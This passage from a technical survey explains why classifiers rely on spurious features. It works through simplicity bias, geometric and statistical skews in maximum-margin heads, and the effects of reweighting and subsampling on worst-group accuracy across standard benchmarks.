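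The penalised network still learned the colour. On images with the digits removed, it and the ERM network both scored 9.4%, as they would if they followed the colour. But the penalised network was much less confident on these images, and when a digit was present, its shape could outweigh the colour. The settings were tuned on the test distribution, so the experiment shows the penalty at its best.

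On CelebA, the penalty raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered its average accuracy by about three points. Some of the gain in worst-group accuracy may come from shifting the boundary between the classes, because this version of the penalty pulled the outputs towards a separate target for each class and had four tuned settings.

These gains came from training whole networks, and the penalty might do less for a linear head. In the two-feature calculation above, it would stop the score from growing but leave the weights in a 5:1 ratio, because every example contains the two features in the same proportion.

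### Missing features and weak features

Studies of simplicity bias often conflate two claims that have different consequences for a head. One is that training leaves the core feature out of the representation. If so, no linear head can use the feature, and last-layer retraining will fail whatever the head's objective.

The other claim is that the representation encodes both features, but the spurious one more strongly. A head fitted to the original data will then rely on the spurious feature, while last-layer retraining on balanced data can recover the core one. Only this claim can explain why a head relies on the spurious feature even when the encoder supplies the core one.

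Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found evidence that networks represent some features more strongly than others. They trained a small network to tell the digit 1 from the digit 5 on coloured backgrounds and examined its 32 final features. Of these, 26 were more than 90% correlated with colour and 4 with shape. Accuracy was 99.9% on images like those in training and 59.1% when the colours were random.

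They then worked out how the maximum-margin head weights repeated features. Suppose the colour and shape coordinates each equal the label y plus noise between −0.5 and 0.5. With one copy of each, the head gives both a weight of 1. With d copies of the colour coordinate, every coordinate gets a weight of 2/(d + 1), so colour gets d times as much total weight as shape. With five copies, the totals are 1.67 for colour and 0.33 for shape. If the colour of a new image then points to the wrong class, colour moves the score at least 0.83 toward that class and shape moves it at most 0.5 toward the right one, so the head is always wrong. With one copy of each, it would be wrong on half of such images.

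To counter this, Addepalli and colleagues refitted the head with an added loss that requires the features to be recoverable from the head's output. Accuracy on randomly coloured images rose modestly, to 64.9%, but colour kept much of its influence.

Unequal strength alone does not explain failure on minority groups. As in the two-point data set, adding training images whose colour points to the wrong class would drive the colour weight to zero, however many copies there were, unless the head could memorise those images.

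The two accounts are therefore compatible. A clean core feature of size c needs a weight of 1/c, which has a squared norm of 1/c². Under the previous section's idealised assumptions, relying on a spurious feature with a 95% majority share takes a squared norm of about 0.19n/σ²_noise. For Waterbirds, with n = 4,795 training images, relying on the spurious feature takes the smaller norm once c falls below about a thirtieth of the length of an example's noise vector. Real noise vectors overlap, which increases the norm needed for memorisation, so the core feature would probably have to be even weaker than this for the spurious solution to have the smaller norm.

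### Do networks discard complex features?

Much of the early evidence for the stronger claim, that networks learn only the simplest features, came from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attributed this to the lack of a general definition of a feature, and rigorously analyzed simplicity bias in networks with one hidden layer. Later experiments more often found that complex features were present but weak.

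Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network to predict two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the two directions of largest variance showed only the easy feature. Training on the hard feature first reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. Because the network had to predict both features, the experiment does not test what happens when one feature is enough to predict the label, which is the case Shah and colleagues studied.

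*Complexity Matters* (2024) addressed that case with spurious features of adjustable complexity. Networks learned the core feature more slowly when the spurious one was simpler or more strongly correlated. But separate subnetworks formed for the two features, and the spurious feature remained after the network had fully learned the core one. This supports refitting the last layer. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to MNIST-CIFAR and reported that trained networks generally respond to the photograph, when it took their top-ranked spectral components as their most important features. This need not contradict the 2020 result, since the final output can ignore information inside the network.

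The amount of training data may also affect which features a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains simplicity bias as a trade-off between the length of the model's description and the length of the data's description given the model. A complex feature makes the model's description longer, so it is worth learning only when there are enough examples for it to shorten the data's description by more. The theory predicts that more data can move a learner from a simple shortcut to a complex core feature, but in other cases to a complex feature that is unreliable.

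Networks do lose some information about core features, particularly near the output. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025) fitted linear classifiers to different layers of frozen networks, using examples from the shifted test distribution. For ResNets, the best earlier layer beat the last hidden layer by 16.8 percentage points on Coloured MNIST and by 6.3 points in worst-group accuracy on MultiCelebA, a CelebA variant with several spurious attributes. A head on the last hidden layer may therefore receive a poorer representation of a core feature than an earlier layer would provide.

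## 2021: Geometric and statistical skews

The two accounts so far explain reliance on the spurious feature by a defect in the core feature, which is noisy or weak in the memorisation account and harder to fit in the simplicity bias account. Many real tasks seem to have neither defect. A cow's shape, for example, identifies it on any background. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why linear classifiers fail even on tasks where a linear boundary in the core features predicts the label perfectly and the spurious feature is sometimes wrong.

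*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* traced reliance on spurious features to two effects of unequal group sizes. A geometric skew makes the maximum-margin classifier itself use the spurious feature. A statistical skew makes gradient descent use it for a very long time, even when the maximum-margin classifier would not.

### The four-point puzzle

Suppose most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand. We can represent each photograph with two coordinates. The core coordinate equals the label y, which is +1 for cows and −1 for camels. The spurious coordinate is yB in a share p of the photographs and −yB in the others, where B is the strength of the background signal. The training set contains four distinct points, (±1, ±B), with many copies of the two majority points and few of the two minority points.

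The maximum-margin problem has only two distinct constraints here:

- w_core + B·w_spu ≥ 1 for majority points,
- w_core − B·w_spu ≥ 1 for minority points.

Adding the two constraints gives w_core ≥ 1, and w = (1, 0) satisfies both with norm 1, the smallest possible. The maximum-margin head therefore gives the background zero weight for any p below 1, even if 999 cows in 1,000 stand on grass.

Yet maximum-margin heads do fail on data with richer core features. Nagarajan and colleagues showed this with MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, which they sorted into 0–4 and 5–9. Their core features were 50,000 random features of each image, built in the same way as those of Sagawa and colleagues, which were enough to separate the two classes linearly. They then appended a spurious coordinate of +100 or −100, with a magnitude about a tenth of the length of the core feature vector.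 This coordinate agreed with the label in 50% to 100% of the training images, depending on the run, and in none of the test images. Test accuracy fell as the agreement in training rose. Accuracy dropped similarly on two classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

### Conditions for an easy task

To make sure that no simpler cause was at work, they restricted their theory to tasks that meet five conditions:

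- A classifier that uses only the core features makes no errors, in training or in testing.
- The core features have the same distribution in training and in testing.
- Within each class, the spurious feature is independent of the core features. For example, the background of a camel photograph gives no information about that camel's exact shape.
- In training, the spurious feature is a single number equal to +B or −B.
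- The core features and the spurious feature occupy separate coordinates. (Rotating all the coordinates together makes no difference to the classifiers studied here.)

The digit task meets all five conditions. Breaking any one of them leads to a failure with a more obvious cause. If the core feature is noisy, the most accurate classifier for the training distribution must also use the spurious feature, as in the model of Sagawa and colleagues. If the core feature moves closer to the boundary at test time, errors follow regardless of the background. If the core and spurious coordinates always add up to y, the two classes lie on parallel lines, and the maximum-margin head gives both coordinates the same weight.

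Frozen encoders probably break the last two conditions. An attribute such as colour can be spread over many features, as it was in the network of Addepalli and colleagues. Nagarajan and colleagues analysed a task with one perfect core coordinate and D spurious coordinates, each of which agrees with the label slightly more than half the time. If D is large enough, the sum of the spurious coordinates perfectly separates the training data, so no training example counts as a minority example. When each coordinate agrees with probability above 1/2 + c/2, the spurious weights together are at least c√D/2 times as long as the core weight. With 10,000 coordinates that agree 60% of the time, this lower bound is about 10. In a version with digits, each pixel of an added channel agreed with the label 55% or 60% of the time in training and never in testing, and the network's test accuracy dropped to zero.

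An encoder may also mix core and spurious signals in the same feature. Suppose the coordinates are y and y + z, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and z is +0.5 or −0.5 regardless of the label. After each point is multiplied by its label, the one nearest the origin is (1, 0.5), so the maximum-margin weights are (0.8, 0.4). The head depends on z even though z has no correlation with the label. Its score on a positive example is 1.2 + 0.4z, which is negative if z is below −3 at test time.

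Nagarajan and colleagues found a similar effect in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 images. They added a line to one colour channel of every image, whatever its class, and made the line brighter in testing. Accuracy fell by at least 27%. When they left only the line in that channel, so that it no longer overlapped the photograph, brightening it did not reduce accuracy.

### Larger training sets need larger norms

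Nagarajan and colleagues fitted maximum-margin heads to the random features of MNIST, without the spurious coordinate, on training sets of increasing size. The norm of the weights grew with the number of examples, as it did for random features of two CIFAR-10 classes. But for the four points, the core-only norm is 1 regardless of the training set's size.

The norm can never fall when the training set grows, because every new example adds a constraint to the minimisation. The measurements also show that it keeps rising. Nagarajan and colleagues suspected that this is because larger samples include rarer and harder examples, which lie closer to the boundary, but they took the growth as given.

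They also looked for growth in whole networks. Because a network has no single agreed margin, they measured how far its weights moved from their starting values before it fitted the training set. This distance grew with the number of examples for a fully connected network on MNIST. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, it grew under plain stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size but levelled off under the Adam optimiser with a shrinking step size. They attributed the levelling-off to the shrinking steps. Some of the fixed-step networks stalled at 99% training accuracy, so the evidence is less clean for networks than for linear heads.

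Let ‖w_all‖ be the smallest norm of a linear head that separates all the training data with a margin of 1 using only core features, and let ‖w_min‖ be the smallest norm of one that does the same for the minority examples alone. Because the minority is much smaller than the whole training set, ‖w_min‖ is much smaller than ‖w_all‖, and the gap between them is the geometric skew.

### How a geometric skew tilts the boundary

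A head can separate the data using only core features, which requires a norm of ‖w_all‖. It can also use the spurious feature to classify the majority and the core features mainly to correct the minority, which requires little norm if the minority is small.

Two points are enough to show the effect. Signed by label, let the nearest majority point be (0.25, 1) and the nearest minority point (1, −1). The larger group has sampled more of the distribution, so it has happened to include a harder example, with a core value of only 0.25. A head that uses only the core coordinate needs a weight of 4 to give the majority point a score of 1. The maximum-margin head has to satisfy

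- 0.25·w_core + w_spu ≥ 1,
- w_core − w_spu ≥ 1.

The minimum-norm solution satisfies both constraints with equality. Adding the two equations gives 1.25·w_core = 2, so w = (1.6, 0.6), with a norm of 1.71. Using the background reduces the norm by more than half.

Within each class, the core features are independent of the background, so a new minority example can have any core value that occurs in the majority. For example, the head misclassifies a minority example at (0.25, −1) because its score is 0.25 × 1.6 − 0.6 = −0.2. The head misclassifies every minority example whose core value is below 0.375, while the core-only head classifies all of them correctly.

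If the nearest points have core values a in the majority and b in the minority, the same calculation gives

w_core = 2/(a + b), w_spu = (b − a)/(a + b),

as long as a is no larger than b and a(b − a) is at most 2. If a = b, the spurious weight is zero, as it was for the four points. A minority example is misclassified when its core value is below (b − a)/2, so only the difference between the two nearest distances matters for errors.

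The head also relies less on a spurious feature when the feature is weak, because using it then reduces the weight norm only slightly. If the spurious coordinate in the example shrinks from ±1 to ±0.1, the maximum-margin weights become about (3.45, 1.38), with a norm of 3.71, and the spurious coordinate contributes only 0.14 to a score. The new minority point (0.25, −0.1) then scores 0.72, so the head classifies it correctly.

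### Theorem 1

Nagarajan and colleagues turned the argument into bounds that hold for any task meeting the five conditions. For B = 1, the spurious weight of the maximum-margin head satisfies

1 − 2√(‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖) ≤ w_spu ≤ ‖w_all‖/‖w_min‖ − 1.

This simplified form omits a small additive term from the lower bound, which matters less as the norms grow. The lower bound also requires the minority norm to be less than about half the majority norm.

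The lower bound starts from a head whose spurious weight is 1. The spurious coordinate alone gives each majority example a score of 1 and each minority example a score of −1, so the core weights must add 2 to each minority score without lowering any majority score. A core vector of length about 2‖w_min‖ does this. Avoiding any drop in the majority scores could in principle require a longer vector, but on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the lengths with and without this requirement were almost the same. The head's norm is then about √(1 + 4‖w_min‖²), and the maximum-margin head cannot exceed this because it has the smallest norm of any head that meets the margin.

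Now suppose the maximum-margin head has a spurious weight below 1. The spurious coordinate adds at most w_spu to any score, so the core weights have to supply at least 1 − w_spu on every training example. That takes a norm of at least (1 − w_spu)‖w_all‖. Combining the two statements gives

w_spu ≥ 1 − √(1 + 4‖w_min‖²)/‖w_all‖.

In the worked example, ‖w_min‖ = 1 and ‖w_all‖ = 4, so this bound guarantees a spurious weight of at least 0.44, and the actual weight is 0.6. The simplified theorem gives only 0 ≤ w_spu ≤ 3. Nagarajan and colleagues chose simple bounds over tight ones to show how reliance on the spurious feature changes with the skew.

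The upper bound comes from the minority group. A positive spurious weight lowers minority scores by w_spu, so the core weights must contribute at least 1 + w_spu to those scores, which takes a norm of at least (1 + w_spu)‖w_min‖. That norm cannot exceed ‖w_all‖, the norm of the core-only solution. When ‖w_min‖ = ‖w_all‖, the spurious weight is therefore zero. For these tasks, the theorem implies that a large enough skew forces the head to use the spurious feature and that without any skew the head ignores it.

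As the correlation in the training data approaches 100%, the minority shrinks, the ratio ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ approaches zero, and the spurious weight rises to about 1. A majority example with a score of 1 would then drop to about −1 if its background changed.

The construction also suggests why errors can be frequent in high dimensions. When the spurious weight is close to 1, the majority examples reach the margin with almost no contribution from the core weights, so the minority examples largely determine those weights. With 6,400 training digits and 99% agreement, the minority has 64 images. The core part of the head would then be little better than a classifier trained on 64 digits, and its score would also have to outweigh the spurious score on new minority examples.

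The bounds do not require more features than examples or depend on why the norm grows. Memorisation through noise coordinates, as in the 2020 model, is one way a geometric skew can arise.

### Which distributions produce a geometric skew

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* that the 2020 theorem does not specify which data distributions make its lower bound positive. They addressed this question with extreme value theory, the branch of probability that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample.

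In the model, the four groups have the same spread around different centres. The label shifts the centre along one direction and the spurious attribute shifts it along another. The point nearest the boundary is an extreme value of its group, so the effect of group size depends on how much more extreme the values in a large sample are than those in a small one. For a normal distribution, the largest deviation in a sample of n is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations, which keeps growing with n. A uniform distribution has fixed limits, and both large and small samples come close to them.

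Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin head can converge to the one it would learn if the minority did not exist. This happens when the largest deviation in the majority exceeds the largest in the minority by at least twice the shift that the spurious attribute causes, plus a small allowance. If the difference between the two extremes instead vanishes relative to that shift, the head converges to the core-only solution. They proved versions of both results for two features and for many.

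Some typical numbers show the contrast. Let the majority have 10,000 examples and the minority 100, with B = 1.

| Core coordinate, signed by label | Nearest majority value | Nearest minority value | Spurious weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 4, standard deviation 1 | 0.28 | 1.67 | 0.71 |
| Uniform between 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.01 |

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) used an easy task with a uniform core feature to study how well one can estimate a classifier's accuracy without test labels. They cited geometric skew as the reason a head trained on a finite sample relies on the spurious feature in such a task. This reliance should shrink as both groups grow, because each group's core-feature value nearest the decision boundary approaches the same edge of the uniform distribution.

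Even with a normal distribution, a large spurious weight causes few errors when there is only one core coordinate. In the first row of the table, the core weight is about 1.02 and the head misclassifies minority examples with core values below 0.70, which is about 1 in 2,100 new minority examples. The core-only head would misclassify about 1 in 32,000, so the skew multiplies the error rate by 15, but the rate is still very small. The low accuracies observed on real minority groups require an additional cause, such as core weight that is spread over many features and determined by few minority examples.

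### Statistical skew on the four points

Nagarajan and colleagues then returned to the four points, where the maximum-margin head ignores the spurious feature. Gradient descent converges to that head only as training time goes to infinity, and they found that a head trained for a finite time still relied on the spurious coordinate. Even after long training, the share of the weight vector along that coordinate seemed to settle at a level that increased with p.

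The dynamics have an exact solution. Take B = 1 and the exponential loss e^(−score). The average loss is

p·e^(−(w_core + w_spu)) + (1 − p)·e^(−(w_core − w_spu)).

Call the majority score M = w_core + w_spu and the minority score m = w_core − w_spu. Under gradient descent with very small steps, each score changes at a rate that depends only on itself:

dM/dt = 2p·e^(−M), dm/dt = 2(1 − p)·e^(−m).

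Here t is the step size times the number of steps. Starting from zero weights, the solutions are

M = ln(1 + 2pt), m = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The core weight is half the sum of the two scores and the spurious weight is half their difference, so

w_spu = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt)/(1 + 2(1 − p)t)].

For large t, the fraction approaches p/(1 − p) and the spurious weight approaches ½ ln(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.9, this limit is ½ ln 9, or about 1.10, while the core weight keeps growing roughly as ln(0.6t).

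| Training time t | Core weight, p = 0.9 | Spurious weight, p = 0.9 | Ratio, p = 0.9 | Ratio, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

The spurious weight never decreases, and its influence fades only because the core weight grows. At p = 0.9, this growth is so slow that the ratio of spurious to core weight would not fall to 0.01 until t is about 10⁴⁸. In their experiment on the four points, Nagarajan and colleagues used the logistic loss and a step size of 0.001, so reaching t = 1,000 takes a million steps, or more than 15,000 passes through their 2,048 training examples in batches of 32.

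The head acquires its spurious weight at the start of training. When all scores are near zero, every example contributes equally to the gradient, and the spurious weight grows 2p − 1 times as fast as the core weight, or 0.8 times at p = 0.9. Later, minority examples have lower scores and so contribute larger gradients than majority examples, which stops the spurious weight from growing. By then, all the gradients are too small to change the ratio of the two weights quickly.

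The logistic loss gives the same limit for the spurious weight. In this case M + e^M = 2pt + 1 and m + e^m = 2(1 − p)t + 1, and the exponential terms dominate the left-hand sides for large t.

This reliance causes no errors on the four points, since the minority score is positive as soon as training starts. Errors appear only when test examples differ from the training examples. At p = 0.9 and t = 1,000, the head would misclassify a minority example if its spurious coordinate were about six times as strong as in training, or if its core coordinate were less than about a sixth as large.

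### Theorem 2

The four-point result extends to any task that meets the five conditions, as long as the training set has no geometric skew. Nagarajan and colleagues ensured this by assuming that the core features of the majority and minority examples have exactly the same empirical distribution. Training starts from zero weights and uses the exponential loss with infinitesimal steps. For large t, on every training example, the ratio of the spurious part of the score to the core part lies between constant multiples of

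ln[(1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / ln t and ln[p/(1 − p)] / ln t.

The constants in the lower bound also depend on B and on the largest score that the maximum-margin head gives to any training example. At p = 0.5 both expressions are zero, and the spurious weight stays at zero when the groups are equal. As p approaches 1, the expression in the upper bound grows without limit.

The upper bound rests on the same balance as the four-point case. When the two groups have identical core features, the gradient on the spurious weight is a positive factor, which depends on the core weights, times

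p·e^(−B·w_spu) − (1 − p)·e^(B·w_spu).

This difference is zero exactly when w_spu = ln(p/(1 − p))/(2B). A spurious weight that starts at zero can approach this value but never pass it, regardless of the core features. Soudry and colleagues had shown that the core part of the score grows like ln t, and combining this growth with the bound on w_spu gives the ratio.

For the lower bound, the positive factor decays as the core features fit the data, but slowly enough that the spurious weight gains a fixed amount early in training and keeps it. Earlier theory had shown that convergence to the maximum margin is logarithmically slow. Theorem 2 shows that the delay is longer when the majority share is larger, and that it favours the spurious feature. Real heads can be affected if they stop far from the maximum margin, as the retrained heads of Hill and colleagues did.

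### Copying the majority

A head or network trained on unequal groups is usually affected by both skews. Nagarajan and colleagues separated them by copying examples, which leaves the maximum-margin head unchanged but gives the copied examples more weight in the average loss.

The experiment started with two versions of each of 30,000 digit images, one with the spurious feature agreeing with the label and one with it disagreeing. The spurious feature was an extra channel whose pixels were all on or all off. These 60,000 images formed the control set, which had neither geometric nor statistical skew. Adding copies of images from the agreeing half until it outnumbered the disagreeing half ten to one gave a second set of 330,000 images with only a statistical skew. A fully connected network was trained on each set.

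The CIFAR-10 version used a ResNet and lines in ten colour patterns, one matched to each class. The control set combined each of 5,000 photographs with all ten patterns, giving 50,000 images. Copying the images with matching patterns then enlarged the set to 455,000. By these counts, matching images outnumbered the others by about nine to one.

The networks trained on the copied sets lost more accuracy than the controls in both tasks, when the spurious feature changed strength and when it stopped agreeing with the label. Differences in difficulty between the two groups cannot explain this, because the sets contained the same distinct images. The CIFAR-10 control was not completely robust either, and Nagarajan and colleagues suspected further causes in how networks learn features, which a theory of linear classifiers would not capture.

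### A linear classifier on tabular data

The test closest to a real linear head used records of people's eating habits, physical condition and lifestyle, labeled by level of obesity. Nagarajan and colleagues dropped the middle level, grouped the rest into two classes and fitted linear classifiers directly to 20 features. They chose preference for public transport as the spurious feature. In the original data, this feature agreed with the label about 47% of the time, and the maximum-margin head gave it a weight of 0.8% of the total norm and classified every test example correctly.

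They then drew a biased training set of 581 people for whom public transport agreed with the label and 10 for whom it did not. The weight on public transport rose to 12% of the norm. The new head correctly classified 99.5% of the test examples where public transport agreed with the label and 57.2% of those where it did not. The norm needed to fit the data without the public transport feature also grew with training set size, as the geometric account requires.

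The 12% probably understates how much the head relied on transport, because the other 19 features included four columns for travelling by car, motorbike, bicycle or on foot. Anyone who prefers none of these prefers public transport, so the head could also get the spurious information from them. People who choose public transport may also differ in other ways, which would break the independence condition and add a source of error besides the geometric skew.

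To test the statistical skew, they built sets of 500 examples with the same number of distinct people in each group, then duplicated majority examples to raise that group's share to 75% or 85%. They trained with the logistic loss for 10,000 passes, far longer than the classifier needed to fit every example. The spurious share of the weights approached zero slowly, and more slowly with the 85% majority.

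### Minority groups without a correlation

A majority and a minority can arise even when no visible feature correlates with the label. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a ResNet to tell cats from dogs in images tinted at random, regardless of the animal. About 99.9% of the training images were bluish, and the rest, about 20, were greenish. When all the test images were greenish, accuracy fell by at least 20%. The drop was smaller when greenish images made up 10% of the training set.

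Each tinted image held the same picture in a blue and a green channel, at different strengths. The sum of the channels is the original picture under either tint. The difference, blue minus green, is a positive multiple of the picture for bluish images and a negative multiple for greenish ones. A linear rule that recognises dogs from the difference therefore works for the bluish majority and gives the opposite answer for the greenish minority. The geometric argument applies because the output of this rule acts as a spurious feature. An audit of a linear head that checks which visible attributes correlate with the label can therefore miss the direction that causes the failure.

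### Evidence from pretrained encoders

No one seems to have measured how the core-only norm grows, or how large ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ is, on the features of a pretrained encoder such as a frozen ResNet-50. The measurements on random features, tabular data and networks trained from scratch all support the premise.

Measuring the norm requires removing the spurious feature first, which is an obstacle in an encoder's output because the background has no coordinate of its own to delete. Nagarajan and colleagues wrote that the field lacked data sets whose spurious features are both natural and measurable. Waterbirds may make the background removable because its birds are cut-outs. One could paste them all onto the same blank background, encode the images and measure the norm on samples of different sizes, though blank backgrounds might be unusual inputs for the encoder.

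Chaudhuri and colleagues came closest to checking this when they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and plotted how each group's final-layer features spread along the direction of largest variance. Unlike a uniform distribution, the histograms had long tails, and their theory predicts a skew when the tails are long. They concluded only that the mechanism might contribute to the failures on this data set. The histograms do not measure the norm of any head, and the direction of largest variance may not be the core direction, where the tails matter most.

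### Different skews, different remedies

Nagarajan and colleagues noted that balancing the two groups by copying minority examples removes the statistical skew but not the geometric skew. They suggested addressing the geometric skew by requiring a larger margin for minority examples than for majority ones.

They also suggested penalising the weights to counter the statistical skew, because this greatly speeds up convergence and needs no group labels. However, the solution still depends on the group sizes unless the penalty is very small. On the four points with p = 0.9, adding 0.005‖w‖² to the exponential loss gives a final core weight of 3.03 and a spurious weight of 0.82. The ratio of spurious to core weight is 0.27, about the same as stopping unpenalised training at t = 100. A penalty 10,000 times smaller lowers the ratio to 0.09.

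Later methods used the distinction between geometric and statistical skews. *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (2022) changes the loss and also blends existing training examples into new ones for the minority groups. The blending targets the geometric skew, because new minority examples, unlike copies, can add constraints that the spurious solution violates.

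## 2020–2025: Reweighting, subsampling and unequal margins

If the maximum-margin objective makes a head rely on a spurious feature, a remedy for separable data has to change the constraints of the maximum-margin problem. Discarding majority examples removes constraints and requiring larger margins on minority examples tightens them, but giving minority examples more weight in the loss leaves the constraints unchanged. Comparing these remedies therefore tests the explanations above.

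### Why weights fade on separable data

Reweighted training minimises Σ aᵢ ℓ(yᵢ(w·xᵢ)), where aᵢ is larger for minority examples. For large scores, the logistic loss of an example is close to

aᵢ e^(−score) = e^(−(score − ln aᵢ)),

so a weight of aᵢ acts like a fixed deduction of ln aᵢ from the score. In Waterbirds, balancing the groups gives each waterbird on land about 62 times the weight of a landbird on land, which amounts to a deduction of 4.1. On separable data the scores grow without limit, and a fixed deduction matters less and less. The limit is the solution of the constraints yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1, in which the weights do not appear.

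Sagawa and colleagues used this equivalence to apply their theorem to both reweighted training and ERM. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) gives a proof for any fixed weights between two positive constants, with a penalty that shrinks to zero. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) studied whether weights change the outcome of gradient descent. According to the summary of that paper in *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025), the weights leave the learned model unchanged but can speed up convergence on imbalanced data.

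The effect of the example weights fades slowly. In the geometric skew example, the majority point (0.25, 1) and the minority point (1, −1) give a maximum-margin head of (1.6, 0.6). Under gradient descent with the exponential loss and very small steps, the head's weights after a long time t are close to (1.6, 0.6)·ln t plus a fixed offset. Only the offset depends on the example weights. It is (−0.57, −0.42) when the two points are weighted equally and (3.11, −1.34) when the minority point has 100 times the weight.

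| Training time t | Spurious/core weight, equal weights | Spurious/core weight, minority × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 10⁶ | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 10¹² | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Limit | 0.375 | 0.375 |

A head misclassifies a new minority example at (0.25, −1) once this ratio exceeds 0.25. The reweighted head classifies this example correctly at t = 1,000 but misclassifies it at t = 1,000,000. Reweighting can therefore help when training stops early, but like copying minority examples, it does not remove the geometric skew.

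### Discarding majority examples

Subsampling keeps all of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from every other group. Sagawa and colleagues tried it on CelebA, where it left four groups of 1,387 images each, 3.4% of the training set in total. A wide ResNet-10 trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network, a narrow one trained on all the images. Average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. On Waterbirds, subsampling kept 4.6% of the images. With subsampling, larger models did better on the worst group instead of worse, both on these two data sets and on their synthetic data.

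They explained the result by the norm a head needs to memorise examples. Under the idealised calculation used earlier for a noisy core feature, suppose there are 10,000 examples with a majority share of 95%, and measure squared norm in units of 1/σ²_noise. A head that relies on the core feature needs a squared norm of about 4,600, and one that relies on the spurious feature needs about 1,900. If we keep the 500 minority examples and only 500 of the majority, the norm for the core feature falls to 460, because there are a tenth as many misleading core values to memorise. The norm for the spurious feature falls only to 1,000, because that feature is now wrong for half the examples, so relying on the core feature now takes the smaller norm.

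However, memorisation is not the only possible explanation for the improvement. Making the groups equal in size also removes the statistical skew and most of the geometric skew, because the nearest examples in each group then tend to lie equally far from the boundary. The subsampling results do contradict the strong form of simplicity bias, in which networks cannot learn the harder feature when an easier one is available, since the CelebA networks learned a pattern from 5,548 images that also held for blond men.

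### Balancing on the four benchmarks

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared balancing with more elaborate methods on all four benchmarks. They trained whole networks, a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, and tried 50 random settings per method. They used group labels in the validation set to choose the setting and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy. This partly explains why their ERM results are far above the earlier ones (79.7% on CelebA, for example, against 41.1%).

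The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent. The last column shows how many percentage points the average over the four benchmarks changed when training used only a weak weight penalty and no early stopping.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Change with weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | −9.4 |
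| Reweighting groups | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | −12.0 |
| Subsampling groups | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | −1.5 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | −10.3 |

With careful tuning, reweighting and subsampling perform equally well. With only weak regularisation, reweighting's lead over ERM shrinks from 4.9 points to 2.3, while subsampling's lead grows from 5.3 points to 13.2. Both this result and the chosen settings fit the theory of linear heads, although the theorem does not cover whole networks. On Waterbirds, the best reweighted network stopped after 3 passes through the data with a weight penalty of 1, while the best subsampled network trained for about 175 passes with a penalty of 0.01.

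Idrissi and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a linear head on synthetic data much like Bayat and colleagues' example. The data had a nearly noiseless core coordinate, a spurious coordinate four times as large and 1,200 noise coordinates. ERM again used the noise coordinates to fit the minority examples. Subsampling produced a head that used the core coordinate, but reweighting did so only if training stopped at the right moment.

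They suggested that reweighting with early stopping works because it resembles subsampling. Their reweighting draws images at random so that each group appears equally often. If one pass draws as many images as CelebA contains, it includes each blond man about 29 times but only about 43% of the non-blond women. The resemblance weakens quickly, though, because after six passes, roughly when their best reweighted CelebA network stopped, training would have included about 97% of the non-blond women.

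Two results limit the case for balancing. On MultiNLI, group DRO beat every other method by more than 8 points. Only about 7% of the sentence pairs there contain a negation word, and Idrissi and colleagues conjectured that balancing is too drastic when the correlation helps on so few examples. Subsampling would keep about 9,100 of the 206,175 pairs. Balancing only the classes, which needs no group labels in the training set, also did badly when it meant discarding data. On CivilComments it lowered worst-group accuracy from 61.3% to 51.2%, perhaps because it randomly removed many of the worst group's scarce examples.

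### When discarding data helps

Standard learning theory does not predict that discarding data will help. Its usual bounds cover every classifier that fits the training set, and removing examples enlarges the set of such classifiers, which makes the bounds worse. Chaudhuri and colleagues instead analysed the classifier that training selects, the maximum-margin head. Its decision boundary lies halfway between the two classes' nearest points, so the effect of discarding examples depends on how far a group's extremes move when the group shrinks.

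In the earlier example with a normal core feature, 10,000 majority and 100 minority examples gave a spurious weight of 0.71. Cutting the majority to 100 examples moves its typical nearest core value from 0.28 to 1.67, the same as the minority's, and the spurious weight falls to about zero. With the uniform core feature, the spurious weight was only 0.01 before subsampling, so discarding 99% of the majority gains almost nothing.

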